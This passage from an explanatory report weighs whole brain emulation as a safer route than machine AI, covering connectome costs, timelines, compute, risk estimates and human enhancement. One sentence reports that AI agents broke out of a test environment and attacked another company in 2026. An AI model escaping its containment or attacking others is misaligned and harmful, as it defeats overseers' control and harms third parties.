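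He nevertheless thinks a mouse map is possible in about five years for $100 million. Besides PATHFINDER, he is counting on expansion microscopy and on a method from the nonprofit E11 Bio (2024) that gives each neuron its own combination of protein labels so that software can tell neurons apart. These methods have not yet worked at the necessary scale. According to a grant abstract published by HigherGov, expanding more than one cubic millimeter of tissue 16-fold is still a goal, and would be about ten times the current limit. A mouse brain is 500 times larger than that goal.

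If software took over the proofreading, Schons estimates that another fly map would cost a few hundred thousand dollars and the first human map about $100 billion. He gets the human figure by multiplying the cost of a mouse map by 1,000. Imaging a human brain in five years at Wellcome's speed would take 48,000 electron microscopes.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle. A consumer gaming computer can run a simple model of a fly brain. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron, which comes to 1 to 2 terabytes for a mouse and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes for a human. Schons estimates that a human model would need 20,000 graphics chips. That is about a thousandth of the world's frontier AI chips. A model with more detailed neurons would need more chips.

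In a brain simulation, moving data between chips is harder than doing the arithmetic. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of natural speed. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth as many as in a real brain. They based the wiring on an MRI scan, which cannot show individual neurons, so better chips would have made the model faster but no more like anyone's brain.

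The main bottleneck changes with the size of the brain. For the worm, it is recording all the neurons and measuring their chemistry. Researchers already have a map of the fly brain, but they still need to learn how strong the connections are, how they change, and how the brain controls the body. For the mouse, they still need affordable proofreading, and then they will have to infer what most of the neurons do because they cannot record them all. Schons calls such inference from structure and chemistry speculative and underexplored. The human brain presents the same problems on a much larger scale.

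### When could a human emulation arrive?

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom divided whole brain emulation into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model and running the model. They put the chance of emulation by 2064 at about 50 percent, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Sandberg later chaired a 2023 workshop on whether people could speed up emulation as AI advanced. The summary from the Foresight Institute, the nonprofit that held the workshop, doesn't estimate when emulation will arrive.

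The work behind the 2025 report led to more detailed estimates. In his 2026 essay, Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or larval zebrafish in three to eight years, if someone invests about $100 million. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives the same range. If that first emulation succeeds, Schons thinks a convincing mouse model could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

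He calls these budgets and dates optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human model could take another 20 to 50 years, which would put it between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. His budget for the whole human project is also smaller than the $100 billion he gives for the first human map, so it depends on mapping becoming much cheaper. He expects the first human model to combine data from many people, so it would behave like a human brain in general rather than any particular person's, and would not count as whole brain emulation as defined here.

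Funding and staffing are modest for such a schedule. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The main US mapping program began with 11 grants worth $150 million over five years, according to NINDS's *NIH BRAIN Initiative launches projects*. The Trump administration later canceled two mouse-mapping grants worth more than $4 million together, according to The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*.

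Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought emulation would probably come in the distant future or after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. One pointed to the Human Brain Project, a European program that ran from 2013 to 2023 and missed its most ambitious goals. But the respondents also thought AI could make emulation arrive sooner.

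AI is already doing this for the steps that happen on a computer. PATHFINDER is an AI system, and Smith's two-day project suggests that connecting a published map to a simulated body no longer takes a large team. The effect on a whole project is smaller. Wellcome expected a mouse map to take up to 17 years, including five for imaging. If AI made the other 12 years of work 100 times faster, the total would still be

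5 + 12/100 ≈ 5.1 years

More microscopes could shorten the imaging, since 100 of them would finish a mouse brain in one year. But fixing, staining and expanding tissue depend on chemical reactions that more equipment can't speed up. Schons also points out that the work has dozens of interdependent steps, so a delay in one holds up the rest.

Experiments on living animals are slow for a different reason. A researcher who wants to know how a mouse's synapses change over a month has to wait a month. If a human model turned out to lack an important molecule, the team could not go back and measure it in the same living brain, and would have to start again with another. That is why Schons wants to succeed with flies or fish, and then mice, before anyone attempts a human.

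## Is brain emulation a realistic alternative to AI?

Brain emulation could be worth starting now, even if it takes decades, if it led to something much safer than machine AI. The main hope is that a mind copied from a person would keep that person's values. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes emulations as "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains."

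About thirty researchers met at the workshop in Oxfordshire to discuss whether a deliberate effort could produce brain emulations before dangerous AI arrived. The strategy would work only under three conditions, all of which critics now doubt: that human-level AI was not about to arrive, that extra effort could greatly speed up emulation, and that this effort did not create new dangers.

### Copying trustworthy people

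Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, suggested emulating unusually intelligent and ethical people, who would be good candidates to design safe machine AI. Computers could run many copies of these emulations, perhaps much faster than biological brains. Psychologists and psychiatrists could screen the emulations for antisocial traits with methods they already use on people. A dangerous emulation would also be easier to stop than a dangerous machine AI, at least at first, because it would have human-level intelligence, and none of the seven billion people who had that in 2017 had taken over the world.

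Bostrom raised an objection in *Superintelligence*. People would probably go on to build machine AI anyway, since it can become more powerful than a copied brain. The world would then go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Eth replied that the emulations would make the later transition safer. Emulation should therefore come first if

*e* + (1 − *e*) × *a*₂ < *a*₁

where *e* is the risk of disaster from the emulations, *a*₁ is the risk from machine AI built without their help, and *a*₂ is the risk with their help. Suppose that emulations carry a 5 percent risk and reduce the risk from machine AI from 30 to 20 percent. The total risk falls to 24 percent. If they reduced it only to 27 percent, the total would be slightly above 30 percent, and the world would have been safer without them.

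*A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) makes a different case for emulation research. It starts from Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that companies can't keep increasing their AI spending so quickly, because a $1 trillion computing cluster is close to the most anyone could afford. If clusters of that size don't produce human-level AI, further progress may depend on ideas from the brain, and Koene thinks emulation research is a good way to find them.

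He expected it to become clear within a few years whether AI progress would stall. So far progress has sped up, which makes the hedge look less necessary. The hedge also poorly serves anyone who wants to avoid machine AI, because it is partly meant to discover how to build machine AI.

### Too late and too expensive?

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives the most detailed case against relying on emulation. It predicts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, but no human emulation before the mid-2040s unless AI does much of the work.

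Even if AI could do all the thinking, the physical work would take 7 to 20 months, because most of the steps have to happen in order. Researchers would need 3 to 12 months to learn how neurons change with experience, since neurons grown in a laboratory take one to three months to mature before each round of experiments. Emulating a mouse and checking the result would take another 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain would take 2 to 4 more. Machine AI would keep improving during that time unless someone stopped it.

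Emulations would also be expensive to run. The author estimates that each would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mostly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. With 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, one emulation would cost $40,000 an hour.

Running the emulation faster would spread that cost over more thinking, but the chips limit its speed. The model has to update its neurons for every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. Each chip would hold about 4.3 million neurons and take about 11 microseconds to update them, but at ten times human speed it would have only 10 microseconds. The chips also need time to exchange signals, so the author puts the practical limit at about five times human speed.

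An hour of emulated human thought would therefore cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a current frontier model.

These figures undermine the idea of using emulations to do trusted work at scale. Eth's argument relied partly on the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that emulations might think about 1,000 times as fast as people. By the memo's figures, one percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2026 could run 20 emulations. At five times human speed, they would do the work of about 100 people, compared with around 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies.

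Developers might reduce the cost by training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. According to the memo, this could work for a few seconds of behavior. But developers might have to run the original emulation for years of simulated time to capture how someone's beliefs change over years. The smaller network might also lose whatever made the person trustworthy.

Emulations would have to be cheap to replace machine AI in the economy, but not if people used them only for a few critical decisions. In a workshop talk summarized by the Foresight Institute, Jacob Cannell argued that emulation must cost no more than human-level AI to be viable. But cheap emulations might be less trustworthy. Eth pointed out that employers in a competitive market would choose which people to copy based on their profitability rather than their ethics.

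The memo also gives reasons to doubt that an emulation would be safe just because it came from a good person. Antidepressants change how people process emotions, and a lack of sleep badly impairs memory. If small chemical changes can do this, an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning could turn out "effectively drunk or insane." Even a perfect copy might not stay trustworthy in circumstances that no human has ever experienced.

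The author adds that developers can examine language models more closely than they can examine people, and will have put far more work into testing them. That is true, but the testing has not made the models reliable. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company. The memo is more convincing on cost and timing than on which kind of mind deserves more trust.

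### What $100 million might achieve

The author also estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research before human-level AI arrives would reduce the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster at a rate of 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. That is 0.003 percentage points, or 3 chances in 100,000, for each billion dollars.

The author assumes that emulations could matter only if governments halted AI development once AI was advanced enough to help build them, because otherwise machine AI would soon outclass them. After the halt, the emulation project would take about 12 months, and earlier research could shorten it slightly. The author guesses that if human-level AI is five years away, all emulation research done before then would save one month. An extra $100 million would account for about 30 percent of that research, so it would save 0.3 months, or nine days.

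Those nine days make a difference only if the halt would otherwise have collapsed just before the emulations were ready. If the halt has the same chance of collapsing every month, then approximately

chance that the time saved matters = (Δ/*L*) × e^(−*T*/*L*)

where Δ is the time saved (0.3 months), *T* is the length of the project (12 months) and *L* is the average length of such a halt. The chance is highest, at 0.9 percent, when *L* is also 12 months. The author lowers it to 0.3 percent because the timing is unlikely to be ideal. The full calculation has four inputs:

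| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that emulations would be useful in principle | 10% |
| Chance that governments halt AI, if so | 10% |
| Chance that the nine days saved make the difference | 0.3% |
| Reduction in risk if emulations arrive in time | 1,000 basis points (10 percentage points) |

Multiplying them gives 0.03 basis points for $100 million, or 0.3 per billion. But the rate falls as spending rises, because such a small field could not use the money well. Spending a full billion dollars would save only half a month and reduce the risk by 0.05 basis points. The author thinks $10 million might be worth spending, because it would reduce the risk at a rate of 1.5 basis points per billion.

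If we assume that a halt will definitely happen, the 10 percent chance of a halt becomes 100 percent and the result rises tenfold, from 0.3 to 3. It then depends on how long the halt is likely to last. This table uses the formula for the time saved instead of the author's rounded 0.3 percent:

| Average length of the halt | Chance that emulations are ready in time | Chance that the nine days matter | Basis points per billion dollars |
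|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14% | 0.68% | 6.8 |
| 1 year | 37% | 0.92% | 9.2 |
| 2 years | 61% | 0.76% | 7.6 |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.41% | 4.1 |
| 10 years | 90% | 0.23% | 2.3 |

A long halt helps emulation but weakens the case for funding it early. If the halt averages ten years, emulations will probably be ready in time whether or not early funding saved nine days. Someone who expects a long halt could wait until it begins and fund the research then.

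All four inputs are guesses. Assuming a 50 percent chance that emulations would be useful makes the result five times as high. Even then, the money would buy very little safety, mainly because so little of today's research would shorten a project that has advanced AI to help it.

### What partial success could produce

The memo treats early emulation research mainly as a poor investment, but *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that the research would do damage, even though a complete human emulation would be very valuable. According to the paper, solving nearly all of the problems would be excellent, but solving between 5 and 95 percent of them would be "quite bad," and a project that makes progress is much more likely to end up in that range.

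The concern is what the essay calls partial brain emulations, which are models of the parts or features that make the brain powerful, along with the tools for making them. An accurate model of how one neuron learns over several days would count, even though it could not speak or think. AI companies could add the model to their own systems and train the combination to be more capable, without copying anything that makes people kind.

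Researchers would probably take the first step away from faithful emulation themselves, by using machine learning to fill in features of the brain that are hard to measure. But it is much easier to train a model to perform well than to make it work the way a person does. The result might resemble its human original for 30 seconds and then gradually become something else.

Eth's paper compared three routes to human-level AI: designing it from scratch, borrowing some of the brain's principles, and emulating a particular person. Eth agreed with Bostrom that the middle route, brain-like AI, was the least safe. It would be messier than a designed system, and so harder to give chosen values, and it would lack the compassion that an emulation inherits. A graph of safety against similarity to a brain would therefore fall and then rise, in the shape of a J, with an unfinished emulation near the bottom.

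The comparison is less clear now than it was in 2017. Eth pictured programmers designing AI by working out the algorithms of intelligence. Today's models learn their abilities from data, and developers find them hard to inspect, so the models share some of the messiness that made brain-like AI look worse.

The essay considers several ways to avoid the danger and finds none satisfactory. Researchers could keep the project secret, but it would be so large and take so many years that people and ideas would leak out. They could copy a brain without trying to understand it, but they would need partial models to check whether the copying worked. They could also leave out learning and emulate only the brain's fast electrical signals. That would avoid the most dangerous discoveries, but the resulting mind would stay accurate for perhaps a minute, and the author thinks it would be about as useful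 as a language model.

Companies already want what such research might discover. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), Flourish is developing brain-inspired AI that would use much less power than large language models. The essay quotes one of its neuroscientists, who wants to collect data to help reveal the brain's "core algorithm."

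So far, however, AI has taken little from neuroscience. An appendix to the memo lists 20 major advances in deep learning and finds that only two owed a direct debt to brain research: the neural network itself and the convolutional network, a design for recognizing images. The memo's author, who produced the appendix with the AI model Claude, estimates that neuroscience now accounts for about 3 percent of AI progress. If $100 million of emulation research is about 7 percent of the relevant neuroscience, it speeds up AI by

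3% × 7% = 0.21 percent, or about 0.8 days a year

The essay replies that AI developers have taken little from neuroscience because neuroscientists have not yet discovered much they could use. Both could be right. Research that never comes close to an emulation won't help AI developers much, but it won't achieve its purpose either. The objection should therefore most worry those who are optimistic about emulation, because the harm grows as the research succeeds.

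Brain research would also matter more to AI development during a halt on AI, when it might be one of the few legal ways to discover new AI methods. For this reason, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would let governments extend its restrictions to brain-inspired AI and connectomics. A halt strict enough to give emulation time could therefore stop emulation research too.

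Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motives, agrees that a project to emulate a whole person would probably create dangerous capabilities before it succeeded. But he thinks some connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, is worth pursuing because different parts of the brain do different jobs. In his view, the cortex runs a general learning algorithm, and understanding it would help people build powerful AI, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate drives, including the social instincts behind compassion and friendship.

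A map of the cortex mostly records what an animal has learned, and only indirectly how it learns. It would also add little to the tens of thousands of papers on the cortex that AI developers can already read. Researchers would learn much more from a map of the deeper regions, which contain hundreds of specialized circuits that few scientists study. Byrnes hopes researchers could use such a map to work out how compassion arises and then give AI a similar drive.

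IFP's *Mapping the brain for alignment* similarly argues that existing brain maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behavior, so developers have to design rewards for AI by trial and error. Even the essay against emulation research says, without much confidence, that Byrnes may be right about connectomics.

A map would still need years of interpretation and experiments. Byrnes has suggested that a basic human connectome might be ready around 2040, or in 2050 or later if funding is short. Scientists could map a mouse brain sooner, but he suspects that human social instincts differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. His argument is a good reason to map certain circuits first, though the results may come too late to influence the first human-level AI.

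### Making people smarter

Instead of emulating brains, people could try to enhance human intelligence. More intelligent researchers might solve safety problems that researchers can't solve now. They might also build dangerous AI sooner, as Byrnes points out, so enhancement would help only if they used their added intelligence mainly for safety.

Biological methods of raising intelligence are slow. Parents who use in vitro fertilization can already have embryos tested for genes associated with intelligence, but a child born in 2028 would not turn 25 until 2053. The gains are also small. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that, with the genetic predictors then available, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. Editing many genes at once might add more, but scientists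 still disapprove of editing embryos that will become children.

Brain interfaces could in principle help adults who already work on AI. *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that fast connections between brains and computers might arrive long before emulations. But investors are mostly paying for medicine. Technopolis News' *Science Corporation valued at $3.5B after $400M round* (2026) describes a company whose main product is an implant that restores some sight to people with macular degeneration. Replacing a lost sense doesn't make someone better at solving problems, and nobody has yet built a brain interface that does.

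One group at the Foresight workshop wanted to use brain interfaces to make AI safer, for example by increasing people's abilities. It estimated that its first experiments would cost less than $1 million each and take under six months. The group received a $1,000 development grant. Another speaker proposed using interfaces to give AI systems richer feedback about what people want. That could improve AI without making anyone smarter, so it would be a safety technology rather than an alternative to AI.

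### How the routes compare

| Route | Time | Cost | Who must agree | Does AI have to slow down first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain emulation | Mid-2040s at the earliest, or about 7 to 20 months with human-level AI to help | Tens of billions of dollars | Funders, regulators and a person willing to have their brain destroyed | Yes |
| Brain-like AI | Unknown | Flourish has raised $500 million | Investors | No |
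| Biological enhancement | More than a decade; about 25 years for embryo selection | Tens of thousands of dollars per child for selection | Parents, doctors and regulators | Yes |
| Brain interfaces for enhancement | Unknown | Under $1 million for an early experiment; far more for a product | Users and medical regulators | Probably |

All four routes are easy to begin, judged by the five conditions for feasibility. One determined funder can provide the money, few other people have to agree, and nobody has to inspect a rival to map a brain or test an implant.

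If one of these routes had to replace machine AI, companies would have to give up a cheap and capable technology for an expensive emulation, or wait for a generation of cleverer researchers to grow up. They would gain nothing from this, so someone would have to compel them and check that they complied. Brain-like AI avoids this problem because its developers expect to profit from it. But Bostrom and Eth considered it the least safe route, so switching to it would not necessarily reduce the danger.

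Timing is the hardest condition to meet. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is about 20 years away. If governments halted AI now and the halt had a constant chance of collapsing, its chance of lasting 20 years would be e^(−20/*L*), where *L* is its average length in years. That is about 2 percent if *L* is five years, 14 percent if it is ten and 37 percent if it is twenty. Carlsmith was reasonably confident only of a halt lasting a few years.

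Governments could wait to halt AI until it could do most of the neuroscience. The emulation project might then take one or two years instead of twenty, but the world would already have the human-level AI that emulation was meant to precede.
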